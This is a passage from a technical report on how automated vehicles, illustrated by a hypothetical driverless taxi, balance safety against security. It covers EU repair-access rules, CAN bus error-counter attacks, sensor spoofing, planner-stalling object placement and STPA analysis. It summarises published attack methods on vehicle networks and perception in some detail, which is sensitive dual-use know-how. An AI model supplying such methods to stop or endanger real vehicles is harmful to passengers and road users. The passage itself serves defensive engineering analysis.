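The manufacturer may also require the toolmaker to keep records. For operations that change the vehicle, the records include each command and when the mechanic sent it. For reprogramming, they also include the software versions at the start and a health check at the end. The manufacturer can ask for the records of a particular repair if it reasonably suspects serious misuse or is investigating a liability claim, tampering or a cybersecurity incident.

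The manufacturer may temporarily suspend access for a tool, workshop or employee over suspected misuse, tampering or a cybersecurity incident, if this is necessary and proportionate. In exceptional cases, it may also suspend access more widely because of a significant cybersecurity incident that is under way or imminent, but it must keep the suspension as narrow as possible. It must notify the approval authority at the same time and provide its evidence. The authority then has ten days to review the decision and must ask for access to be restored if the suspension is manifestly unjustified or disproportionate.

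Ten days without access is a long time for a workshop that specialises in one make. It can also affect safety, because while a fleet operator can leave a taxi with a faulty sensor in the depot, a private owner may keep driving. But if an attacker has stolen the credentials of a popular tool, waiting for an authority to approve a suspension could expose thousands of vehicles. It is probably better to suspend access immediately and review the decision soon afterwards, provided that the authority has staff who can judge the evidence in time.

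### When the vehicle is moving

Under the old rule, while the vehicle was moving, a tool could read data but do nothing else. Under the new one, the manufacturer may impose this restriction, as long as it also applies to the manufacturer's own dealers. A plausible reason for the change is that some calibration procedures require driving the vehicle. However, the law no longer guarantees that a moving vehicle will refuse commands from the diagnostic port, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice in its own safety and security analyses.

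Making diagnostic access read-only while the driverless taxi is moving makes sense, since no mechanic should be working on it in traffic. The restriction lifts whenever the taxi stops, however, including at a red light with passengers on board. An attacker who can forge the speed message could also lift it while the taxi is moving, as with the software-loading requirement discussed earlier.

A better condition would be that the taxi is out of service. The operator could switch it to a maintenance mode before a mechanic starts work, and the taxi could leave that mode before accepting passengers. Appendix 4 does not mention such a mode. A manufacturer that required it would have to show that the mode did not restrict independent workshops more than the appendix allows. Noerr expects future disputes to be about whether particular security designs stay within these limits.

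### What the conditions protect against

The value of each condition depends on the attacker:

- A passenger with a generic tool has no credentials, so authentication stops them from doing more than reading basic data.
- A thief who steals a workshop's tool may have valid credentials. If these last 24 hours and fit one vehicle, the thief can misuse one taxi for a day. With a secret shared by all vehicles of the type, the whole fleet would stay exposed until the operator had updated every taxi.
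- A dishonest mechanic passes every check, but the records make it easier to find out who loaded the altered software.
- Someone who connects a device to the CAN bus behind the gateway avoids all these checks. The control units then have to protect themselves.

Security engineers therefore want monitoring as well. Yekta and colleagues propose that vehicles log invalid requests, critical operations and messages from unexpected places, and send the logs to a central team. A request to reprogram the brakes at high speed would be suspicious, as would a series of seed requests without replies. The central team could also compare the log with the maintenance plan, which the vehicle doesn't have. In a paper-only evaluation, these methods covered almost all of the 53 attack techniques in a published catalogue. But real workshops produce many failed requests, which could cause false alarms. Monitoring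 also works better against slow attacks than against a command that fires an airbag at once.

Attackers can also target repairers' access by blocking diagnostic communication, the subject of *The Vehicle May Be Sick*. A mechanic who can't read the fault codes may replace the wrong part or miss a dangerous fault, so security includes keeping diagnostics available to the people who should have access.

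### Rights on paper and work in the garage

Manufacturers have good reason to check who changes a vehicle's software, because they have to protect the fleet and may face liability claims. But their dealers also compete with independent workshops, and a security measure can give manufacturers a commercial advantage, even an unintended one. The requirement to treat dealers and independent workshops equally, with an outside authority to review suspensions of access, therefore matters as much as the technical rules.

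Independent repairers still have reason to complain. Two days after the new regulation took effect, the Commission published an evaluation of EU competition rules for the repair market, in which it concluded that the rules still protected competition. Leroy (2026) reports in *Après-vente automobile* that the evaluation also described many difficulties independents have in getting data. *Freie Werkstätten im Nachteil*, in Autohaus, reports that a trade association in the German state of Baden-Württemberg warned in September that workshops must also be able to use their legal rights in practice.

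The regulation itself causes part of the delay. From 23 December 2026, manufacturers must give independent toolmakers the software or information they need to configure control units and pair replacement parts. The deadline is June 2027 for some older vehicle types and June 2028 for work that involves software updates. The security conditions in Appendix 4 have applied since June 2026, so manufacturers could tighten access two years before independents get everything they need to install updates with their own tools.

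### The United States

American repairers face similar software restrictions. The federal government's main step in 2026 was a memorandum, signed by President Trump on 29 June, to make it easier for owners to repair their vehicles. It mainly concerns emissions systems and replacement parts, not diagnostic software or tools, according to Carscoops' *The White House Wants To Make It Easier*. *Do Independent Shops Have The Same Vehicle Data Access As Dealerships?* (Tsui, 2026) reports that right-to-repair laws also leave gaps in access to the data that vehicles send wirelessly. The EU regulation covers such remote access if the manufacturer uses it for repairs or offers it to its dealers, but lets the manufacturer charge a proportionate fee.

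*Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) surveyed independent workshops across the United States. Of the mechanics who responded, 88% had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software. About one repair in five needed the manufacturer's software, and for these the median estimate of the time spent buying it, downloading it, logging in and waiting was 1.25 hours. *Closing Shop* estimates the national cost at about $12 billion a year. This figure may be too high, because it rests on mechanics' own estimates and Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly campaign for the right to repair. It also combines the cost of security checks with the cost of clumsy software and expensive subscriptions, which manufacturers could reduce without weakening security.

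Wiens and colleagues want lawmakers to stop manufacturers from requiring secure gateways for ordinary repairs. The EU was in a similar position between the 2023 judgment and the 2026 regulation, when manufacturers could not impose their own conditions on such repairs. It changed this because an attacker can also use the port a mechanic uses to calibrate a camera. American lawmakers could still meet many of the repairers' demands by limiting prices and letting independent bodies issue credentials, while keeping authentication for work that changes how the vehicle behaves.

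## Can an attacker stop the vehicle by triggering its fallback?

An automated vehicle stops when it can no longer tell whether it is safe to drive, so an attacker who can create that doubt can make it stop. The attacker doesn't need to take control of the steering or brakes, because the vehicle brakes by itself, as its safety requirements demand. For the driverless taxi, the two sides might write:

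*If the taxi cannot establish that it can continue safely, it shall stop.*

*No unauthorised person shall be able to make the taxi stop.*

No design can fully meet the security requirement, since anyone can stop a taxi by stepping in front of it. But this stops only one taxi, and only while the person stands there. An attack is more serious if a small act can stop a taxi for a long time, stop it in a dangerous place, or stop many taxis at once. The EU rules require a taxi to wait for a self-check or an operator after a fallback stop, so one second of disturbance can block a lane for many minutes.

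### Making a healthy control unit look faulty

A control unit with a broken transmitter could spoil every message on the CAN bus. To prevent this, each unit counts its own errors. A failed transmission adds 8 to the count and a successful one subtracts 1, so the count rises over time only if more than one message in nine fails. Once the count exceeds 127, the unit can no longer interrupt other units' messages to report an error. Once it exceeds 255, the unit disconnects itself from the bus.

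In *Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable*, Cho and Shin (2016) showed that an attacker who controls one unit can use this mechanism to disconnect another. The attacker sends messages that collide with the victim's, and the victim counts each collision as its own error. Because the bus hardware automatically repeats failed messages, a single collision sets off a rapid series of errors. On a test bus, one attack message pushed the victim's error count past 127, and repeated collisions disconnected the victim in every trial.

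Cho and Shin then connected their equipment to a 2013 Honda Accord and a 2016 Hyundai Sonata, with both cars immobilised. They raised an original control unit's error count past 127 in 13 of 15 attempts on the Honda and 14 of 15 on the Hyundai. However, the only unit they fully disconnected in the cars was one they had added themselves. The original units would probably have disconnected too, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

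Message authentication codes don't prevent this attack, because the collision destroys the message before the receiver can check its code. An intrusion detector may also mistake the attack for a wiring fault. According to Cho and Shin, most cars responded to a disconnected unit by reducing their performance and lighting a warning lamp for the driver. The taxi has no driver to see the lamp. If its perception computer disconnects, the braking messages stop, and after 50 milliseconds the brake controller starts an emergency stop. From 50 km/h, the taxi stops in its lane about 3.5 seconds later.

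Cho and Shin's remedy relies on a rule that only one unit may send messages with a given label. If a unit's messages fail 16 times in a row and another message with the same label then gets through, the cause is almost certainly an attack, so the unit resets its error count. In their test, this kept the attacked unit connected, but the repeated messages still take up time on the bus and can delay others.

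A cruder attack is to flood the bus with high-priority messages. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) estimates that this takes about 8,000 messages a second on a bus running at the maximum speed of 1 million bits per second. Flooding is much easier to detect than a few collisions, but it also stops the perception computer from sending messages.

Later research has made the collision attack faster. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes versions that disconnect the victim in a single round, where the 2016 attack needed about 20. Of 107 papers that propose defences, 88 mainly protect integrity, by preventing forged messages, and only 5 mainly protect availability, by keeping genuine messages flowing. Serag and colleagues found no effective defence against any of the four kinds of attack that block communication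 by interfering with the bus controllers.

They count a defence as effective only if it prevents nearly every form of the attack without requiring major hardware changes or slowing the bus too much, so some defences they reject may still help. They also conclude that most of these weaknesses carry over to newer in-vehicle networks, so replacing CAN would not be enough.

The same problem can occur in other protocols. *The Vehicle May Be Sick* reports that some interfering messages made a real vehicle's diagnostic communication detect an error and stop receiving. The diagnostic tool then repeated its request a fixed number of times. This attack also uses error handling to end communication, but it blocks a repair and doesn't stop a moving car.

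### Which safety mechanisms can an attacker use?

Nasser, Ma and Muralidharan (2017), in *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems*, propose finding such mechanisms in advance by asking whether someone can trigger them over the network, and whether the response disables a safety function or does something more drastic, such as restarting the control unit. If both are true, engineers should look for a way to prevent the attack. If they can't, the control unit should at least record further signs that help tell an attack from a fault.

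The taxi's 50-millisecond timeout meets both conditions, because an attacker can block the braking messages over the network and the response takes the taxi out of service. A test for damaged memory cells usually meets only the second. It may respond with a restart, but network messages can't normally make a memory cell fail.

Nasser and colleagues exclude attackers who already control the unit, because they expect such attackers to avoid triggering any protection. This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but one who wants to stop the taxi may prefer to trigger a genuine safety mechanism, because the fault record will then look like the result of a loose connector.

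### Showing the sensors something that isn't there

An attacker can also make sensor data unreliable from outside the vehicle, by dazzling a camera, projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road or firing laser pulses at the lidar. As explained earlier, authentication doesn't detect these attacks.

A false obstacle can cause a crash even if the taxi brakes perfectly. Suppose the taxi is driving at 50 km/h, with a car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The taxi brakes hard for a projected image of a pedestrian, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time the second car travels nearly 21 metres, so it hits the taxi if both cars brake equally hard. Braking more gently would protect the car behind but endanger a real pedestrian.

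Attacks on sensors need some equipment and preparation. The projector must be bright enough, and the laser must hit a moving lidar at the right moments. An attacker may get the same result with much less effort by putting real objects where the taxi's planning software will misjudge them.

### Boxes beside an empty road

The planning software decides whether to drive on, change lanes or stop. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations where harmless objects make it stop or abandon a lane change unnecessarily. They assumed the attacker could only add ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car. They excluded boxes directly in front of the vehicle, because it should stop for those.

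One flaw they found was in Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo kept 40 cm clear of every stationary object. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide, so with a box just outside the lane on each side, Apollo calculated the free width as

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The software assumed a vehicle width of 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the vehicle would wait indefinitely. Autoware, another open-source system, kept 1.2 metres clear and had a similar flaw on wider roads.

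Wan and colleagues automated the search with a tool called PlanFuzz. It works as follows:

- Engineers write down a rule of normal driving, for example that stationary objects completely off the road should not stop a vehicle from following its lane.
- PlanFuzz places objects at random, then moves any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest permitted position.
- It runs the planning software and measures how close the software came to a wrong decision, for instance how many more centimetres of free width it would have had to lose.
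- It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies them, and repeats.

The third step matters because the output is usually just "drive" or "stop", which doesn't show whether a small change brought the software closer to stopping. PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planning programs from Apollo and Autoware, taking an average of 46 seconds per flaw when it started from suitable scenes. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. Seven of the flaws could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

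In another case, two bicycles parked beside a junction with four stop signs kept Apollo waiting for them to go first. A car following closely could also prevent Apollo from ever changing lanes. Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the attacks in a simulator with the complete driving software. For a physical test, they drove a car manually past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin and recorded the sensor data. When they fed the data to Autoware, it decided to stop in every frame. They didn't test an automated vehicle on a public road or examine a commercial robotaxi's software.

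Probably only one of the nine flaws was a programming mistake. The others came from deliberately cautious settings, which are harder to correct because less caution could cause a collision. Wan and colleagues suggest that the safety margin could depend on speed. For example, if Apollo needed only 20 cm on each side at walking pace, the free width in the narrow lane would be 2.3 metres and the car could creep past the boxes. The margin would also have to allow for vehicle size and road conditions. They left designing such a rule to future work.

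In 2022, most industrial planning software consisted of hand-written rules. A planner trained on driving data may have no fixed 40 cm margin for an attacker to exploit, but it may have learned to be equally cautious, and engineers would find it harder to work out why it stopped.

### Deliberate stops and accidental ones

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis to protest the expansion of driverless services. The cars stopped and generally stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. The activists had deliberately triggered the fallback without electronics and at almost no cost. But this method needed a person next to each car, and that person could also undo it in seconds.

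The larger stoppages since then appear to have been accidents. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, the cars sometimes request remote confirmation first. So many did this at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

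A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 800 taxis and ten remote staff, who together can answer 20 requests a minute if each request takes 30 seconds. Normally each taxi sends a request once every two hours, so the staff receive fewer than seven a minute and hardly any taxi has to wait. During the power cut, each moving taxi sends a request every ten minutes. The queue grows until only 200 taxis are moving, because 200 taxis send the 20 requests a minute that the staff can answer. The other 600 are stopped, and each waits about 30 minutes for help.

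An attacker could stop this fleet by prompting slightly more than 13 extra requests a minute, which makes the queue grow. The situations that prompt these requests don't have to be ones that no taxi can handle. Creating them with boxes and cones would take many helpers, but an attacker could prompt the requests from one place by sending false data to the whole fleet.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in groups. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo later announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. If this information makes the cars more willing to cross dark junctions by themselves, a forged report of a power cut could make them less careful, so the information also needs protection.

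The stoppage in Wuhan was more abrupt. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the city's roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that some stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A July article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports rear-end collisions, and says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal risk strategy of stopping in the lane.

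That explanation is plausible but not official, and Baidu had not published the cause by early September. An industry insider told 澎湃新闻 that the cars had probably set off a safety self-check. Nothing in these reports points to an attack. But if losing the cloud connection did stop the cars, an attacker could cause a similar stoppage by blocking the servers or the mobile network, without breaking into any vehicle.

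China suspended new robotaxi authorisations after the incident but had resumed them by July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Service returned to parts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard completed in June would require automated vehicles to be able to cope on their own when communication is unreliable or remote assistance fails.

Other stoppages had more ordinary causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars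 meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities. Only some of these situations would be useful to an attacker, who could easily buy a traffic cone but couldn't flood a street on demand.

### How often would a fleet stop for nothing?

So far the taxi has stopped because it couldn't drive normally. It might also stop because it suspects an attack, even though everything seems to work. Suppose its intrusion detector raises one false alarm in 10,000 hours of driving. For a taxi that drives 15 hours a day, that is one false alarm in nearly two years. But a fleet of 2,500 such taxis drives 37,500 hours a day, so it has

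37,500 / 10,000 = 3.75 false alarms a day

If every alarm stops a taxi, the fleet makes nearly four needless stops a day, or about 1,370 a year. Even if only one in a thousand of these stops injures someone, the detector causes more than one injury a year.

As with disabling a stolen taxi, stopping is worthwhile only when p × C > S, where p is the chance that an attacker can make it dangerous to continue, C is the expected harm of continuing in that case, and S is the expected harm of stopping at that place and moment. Suppose a dangerous attack happens somewhere in the fleet once a month and the detector always notices it. In 30 days there are then about 112 false alarms and one real one, so p is about 0.9%. Stopping is worthwhile only if continuing under attack would be more than about 110 times as harmful as stopping. That may be true on a quiet street, where stopping does little harm,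 but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

Now suppose pranksters learn to set off the alarm and do so 20 times a day, but can't affect the taxi in any other way. Over 30 days there are about 713 alarms, only one of which means that continuing is dangerous, so p falls to 0.14%. Engineers who count every prank as a real attack would conclude that 84% of alarms are real and make the taxi stop almost everywhere. The pranksters are attacking the fleet, but they want the taxi to stop. The taxi's response should therefore depend on what the attacker could do if the taxi kept driving.

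### Why lowering the alarm threshold helps an attacker

Engineers can trade false alarms against missed attacks by changing how much evidence the detector requires. For example, suppose it counts transmission errors in the taxi's braking messages and raises an alarm if there are k or more within one second. Interference causes an error every 35 seconds on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least k errors in a given second is approximately

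λᵏ / k!, with λ = 1/35

and the fleet can expect these false alarms:

| Errors needed in one second (k) | One false alarm per | Needless stops in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 hours of driving | about 510 a day |
| 4 | about 10,000 hours | nearly 4 a day |
| 5 | about 1.8 million hours | one in 48 days |

Lowering the threshold from five errors a second to three may reveal an attacker who is trying to go unnoticed. But it also causes hundreds of needless stops a day and makes it easier for an attacker to stop the taxi on purpose. A crude transmitter that can corrupt only three messages a second would now be enough to stop it.

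Raising the threshold helps less against attackers than the table suggests. Random errors are far less likely to reach a higher threshold because more of them have to coincide, but an attacker can cause the extra errors on purpose. In Cho and Shin's attack, a single message causes a burst of 16 errors, which would exceed all three thresholds. Real interference also comes in bursts, so a threshold of 5 would probably cause more false alarms than the table shows.

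Detecting attacks more reliably doesn't by itself prevent an attacker from stopping the taxi. A second message with the same label is a reliable sign of an attack, but if the taxi stops whenever it detects one, an attacker can stop it by sending one. Cho and Shin's design responds to this sign with a reset that keeps the unit connected, so the attacker gains much less.

### Looking again before stopping

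Comparing several sensors helps to reject false obstacles, but designers must decide what the taxi does when the sensors disagree. If it stops, an attacker can halt it by fooling just one sensor, but if it ignores the disagreement, it may hit a pedestrian whom only one sensor detected.

Suppose the taxi has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and each misses a real pedestrian 1% of the time, independently of the others. If any one sensor can trigger the brakes, the taxi misses one pedestrian in a million. Requiring two sensors to agree means an attacker has to fool two of them to trigger the brakes, but it raises the miss rate to about one pedestrian in 3,400. Assuming independence is optimistic, since heavy rain or fog can affect several sensors at once.

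Slowing down gives the taxi time to collect more evidence. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but less than 4 metres from 20 km/h, so it can approach a doubtful obstacle slowly and still stop if the obstacle is real. On a fast road, however, a slow taxi is itself a hazard, and an attacker may be satisfied with slowing the fleet to 20 km/h across the city.

### Choosing where to stop

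If the taxi has to stop, it may be safer to continue to a lay-by first. Suppose stopping in the lane has an expected harm of 10 units and stopping in a lay-by 30 seconds ahead has 1. If an attacker has control of the brakes, each further second of driving adds 5 units on average. Driving on then adds p × 150 units, so the lay-by is the better choice as long as

p × 150 < 10 − 1, which means p < 6%

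Given the detector's p of 0.9%, the taxi should continue to the lay-by. It should stop at once if there is strong evidence that someone is forging braking messages.

The calculation assumes that the harm builds up steadily, but an attacker could cause all of it in the first second. The taxi also needs working sensors and steering to reach a safe place to stop. If the attack has affected the sensors, the taxi may classify a bus lane or a fire station entrance as safe. Attackers can also learn which stopping places the taxi tends to choose and block them.

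### Disconnecting a compromised unit

If the taxi can identify which control unit an attack is coming from, it can disconnect that unit and keep driving. This works well if the unit isn't needed for driving. For example, a compromised door controller could stay disconnected until the taxi has stopped, as long as passengers can still open the doors with the mechanical handles.

Serag and colleagues warn that disconnecting a safety-critical unit may be more dangerous than the attack. For example, if a brake unit is attacking the entertainment system, it would make no sense to suspend the brakes. They also describe a design in which relays along the bus disconnect one section after another until they find the one the attack comes from. This search takes time, and disconnecting a section can cut off healthy units in that section.

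The taxi may also disconnect the wrong unit. A CAN message doesn't identify its sender, so a hacked door controller can send messages with the perception computer's label. If the taxi responds by disconnecting the perception computer, it makes the emergency stop the attacker wanted. Some detectors recognise the sender by small differences in voltage, but attackers have found ways to distort these differences. A small guard device between each unit and the bus would be more reliable because it can block its own unit, but every unit would need one.

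A taxi that disconnects its perception computer has to remain fail-operational, so it needs a backup to take over. The backup should run different software so that the attacker can't use the same flaw again. *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* (Washington University in St. Louis) describes a 2022 framework that guarantees access to some essential controls, such as the brakes, during an attack. This lets the taxi stop in a controlled way, though it doesn't remove the attacker.

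### Asking for help

A remote operator can often see that a supposed obstacle is harmless and tell the taxi to continue. The taxi must authenticate the operator's commands, or attackers could send their own. But authentication doesn't help if the attacker jams the connection, and the operator may be relying on the same deceptive images as the taxi. Wan and colleagues mention a Waymo car held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car requested remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team had to come.

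Help could also come from other vehicles. Jolak, Rosenstatter and colleagues (2022) propose in *RIPOSTE* that a car under attack ask a central server for the best response. The server tests several responses, such as isolating or restarting a component, on cars of the same type in a workshop and sends back the most successful one. Four security and safety experts, a very small sample, watched a video of the design and judged it slightly unsafe. Waiting for the server is an obvious difficulty. A taxi at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second, so it needs a safe response of its own in the meantime.

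### Limiting repeated stops

After a stop turns out to be needless, the taxi could require stronger evidence before it stops for the same reason again. The pranksters would then be able to stop it once or twice but not all day. But an attacker could use this rule to make the taxi less cautious. If someone projected a pedestrian at the same crossing five times, the taxi might then fail to stop for a real pedestrian there.

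Limiting how long each stop lasts is safer. If the taxi brakes for an obstacle that then vanishes, it could check its sensors and brakes and drive on within a few seconds, without waiting for an operator. An attacker could still make it brake, but would have to do so repeatedly to block the road, which makes the attacker easier to find. The taxi should still brake every time for anything that looks like a person.

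## How do engineers find conflicts by structured analysis?

Engineers already know to check door locks, authentication delays, diagnostic access and emergency stops for conflicts. To find conflicts specific to a new vehicle, they have to compare its safety and security requirements systematically. Software can automate part of this comparison, but most methods guide engineers' judgement.

### Relationship matrices

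A relationship matrix is a table whose rows and columns list requirements or protective measures. For each cell, engineers ask whether the two items help, hinder or do not affect each other.

The six-step model links several such matrices. Cui, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Analysis Framework of Safety and Security for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an extended version in which engineers list:

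1. the vehicle's functions, such as perception
2. its components, and the functions each one serves
3. possible failures, and the components each one affects
4. possible attacks, and the failures each one can cause
5. safety measures, and the failures each one covers
6. security measures, and the attacks each one covers

In the last step they also compare every safety measure with every security measure and mark the pair as complementary, conflicting or independent.

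Engineers fill in some of the matrices by judgement and calculate others by multiplication. For example, this product gives the attacks that each safety measure covers:

XA = XB × ABᵀ

XB records which failures each safety measure covers, and AB records which failures each attack can cause. Multiplying XB by ABᵀ (AB with its rows and columns swapped) gives a list of which measures defend against which attacks, but this list can be wrong. Suppose the driverless taxi's checksum covers wrong braking messages, and forgery can cause wrong braking messages. The product then lists the checksum as a defence against forgery, although an attacker can easily compute a correct checksum. Engineers therefore need to check the calculated entries too. The entries for conflicts always come from judgement.

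In their worked example, Cui and colleagues mark a conflict between cryptography and combining data from several sensors, because encryption might prevent the computer that combines the data from reading it. This isn't a problem if the computer has the keys, so the mark is a reason to look more closely, as they recommend, rather than proof of a conflict.

The original six-step model needs 21 matrices. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Zhou (2019), in *AVES*, report that building it for an automated vehicle took a long time and produced redundant information. Their AVES framework has four matrices:

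- requirements against requirements, with an X for each conflict
- requirements against measures, with an estimate of how well each measure satisfies each requirement
- measures against measures, with an X for conflict and an O for support
- measures against the components needed to implement them

Engineers work through these matrices for the vehicle concept and again for the detailed design. If they can't resolve a conflict between measures, they go back and choose different measures.

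For three safety measures and three security measures in the taxi, part of the third matrix might look like this:

| Safety measure | MAC and freshness value on braking messages | Outside handles open only for the passenger who booked | Diagnostic port admits only authenticated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum and counter in braking messages | O | – | – |
| Emergency stop after 50 ms without a valid braking message | X | – | O |
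| Doors unlock after a crash signal | – | X | O |

The MAC supports the checksum because it also detects corrupted messages. Authentication at the diagnostic port supports the other two safety measures because it keeps a passenger from using the port to silence the perception computer or fake a crash signal. The door requirements conflict because rescuers need to open the doors but haven't booked the taxi.

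The conflict between the MAC and the emergency stop is harder to spot. Suppose an electrical fault makes the brake controller restart for 20 ms and lose its freshness counter. With a MAC, the controller rejects genuine messages until it recovers the counter, and after 50 ms it starts an emergency stop. Without a MAC, it would accept the next braking message and the taxi would drive on. An engineer who knows only that the taxi authenticates its braking messages would probably leave this cell empty.

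An O would also be correct in the same cell because, if the perception computer crashes, the MAC keeps an attacker's forged messages from preventing the emergency stop. Engineers can avoid having to choose one symbol by putting "reject forged messages" and "require the current counter" in separate columns.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts between high-level requirements can be hard to identify, and they consider the first matrix particularly useful once technical details are available. But those details don't help with conflicts that involve more than two items. The taxi's latency budget has 6.8 ms to spare before the team adds authentication. If three security checks each add 3 ms, any two fit but all three don't, so the team could correctly mark every cell "no conflict" and the taxi would still brake too late.

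### Unsafe control actions

A matrix is only as complete as the lists along its sides. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps engineers write those lists. Its starting point is that accidents can result from inadequate control even when no part has failed. Engineers proceed as follows:

1. They list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
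3. For each command, called a control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to withhold it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They turn each unsafe case into a constraint, a statement of what the controller must or must not do.
5. They look for causes of the unsafe cases and derive further constraints from them.

STPA-Sec, by Young and Leveson, applies the same steps to states that an attacker could exploit. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combined the two analyses. According to *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (2021), STPA-SafeSec adds a diagram of the physical components behind each control loop, such as network devices and connections. Analysts consider attacks on the integrity and availability of these components and map the safety and security constraints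 to the components. They can then prioritize components where a fault or attack could violate many constraints or especially critical ones.

In the taxi, the perception computer sends braking demands to the brake controller, which operates the brakes, and sensors report the result. (*Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* applies the method to a similar function, automatic emergency braking.) Analysing the braking demand might give these constraints:

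| The demand is | Safety constraint | Possible attack | Security constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The brake controller must apply the brakes when the perception computer demands it | Block the message | Outsiders must not be able to block braking messages |
| Given wrongly | The brake controller must not brake hard when there is no danger | Forge a demand | The brake controller must not apply the brakes when it can't verify the demand |
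| Too late | The brakes must reach full force within 340 ms of the obstacle becoming visible | Delay or replay a message | The brake controller must check that each message is fresh before acting on it |
| Stopped too soon | The brake controller must hold the brakes until an emergency stop is complete | Forge a demand of zero | The brake controller must not release the brakes when it can't verify the demand |

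The constraints in the last row reinforce each other, since both keep the brakes on. To compare constraints from different rows, engineers can use a form that Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, adapted from earlier work by Thomas. It splits each constraint into who acts, whether they must or must not, what they do, and when:

- brake controller / must / apply the brakes / when the perception computer demands it
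- brake controller / must not / apply the brakes / when it can't verify the demand

The two constraints apply to the same controller and the same action, but one requires the action and the other forbids it. They conflict if both can apply at once, which happens when the perception computer sends a genuine demand while the freshness counter is out of sync.

The comparison is less useful for timing. The "too late" row contains a deadline and a check that takes time, but the four-part form reveals no contradiction because "reach full force" and "check the message" are different actions. STPA prompts engineers to write the deadline down, but they still need the latency budget to find out whether the check leaves enough time to meet the deadline.

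Sources disagree about how much STPA-SafeSec itself helps with conflicts. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) reports that the analysis may reveal conflicts but is manual and requires knowledge of the field. Pereira and colleagues object that the method doesn't address how safety and security constraints relate to each other. Both can be right, because an analyst who maps two opposing constraints to the same component may notice the conflict without being told to look for it.

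Pereira and colleagues tried their own comparison on a bank's revolving door. They derived 12 safety constraints with STPA and 10 security constraints with a US guide to security risk assessment. In an emergency, one safety constraint required the guard to unlock the door, while a security constraint prohibited unlocking it.

They found this conflict partly because both constraints used the word "emergency". If one team had written "fire" and the other "robbery", they would have missed it by comparing the wording, even though a robber could set off the fire alarm. Two of the safety constraints also conflict with each other. The door must unlock in an emergency, but it must never unlock while an armed person is in the entrance lane. Engineers won't find this conflict if they only compare safety constraints with security constraints. They would find it with Thomas's original test, which identifies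 situations where giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous.

Comparing every pair of requirements can take too long when a system is complex. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) reports that STPA can produce up to a few thousand requirements for a system as complex as an autonomous vehicle and the systems around it. 2,000 requirements form about 2 million pairs, which would take one person nearly 20 years to compare at one minute per pair. Pereira and colleagues found manual analysis infeasible in practice for an aircraft's flight management system and began developing tools for the task.

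Engineers could compare only constraints on the same control action. If the 2,000 requirements are spread evenly over 100 control actions, they would have 19,000 pairs to compare, which would take about eight weeks. But they would miss conflicts between constraints on different actions, for example when encrypting camera images takes processor time away from planning.

STPA also doesn't show how often a conflict would arise. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that Pereira's method treats safety as a control problem, not as a matter of how likely parts are to fail. *UniSTPA* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues combined an improved STPA-SafeSec with a probability model to address risk in connected automated vehicles.

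Engineers can use STPA to derive the requirements and a matrix to compare them. AVES uses STPA for its safety and security analysis. Sabaliauskaite, Liew and Cui combine STPA with the six-step model in *Integrating Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Security Analysis Using STPA Method*.

### The trigger-and-stop rule

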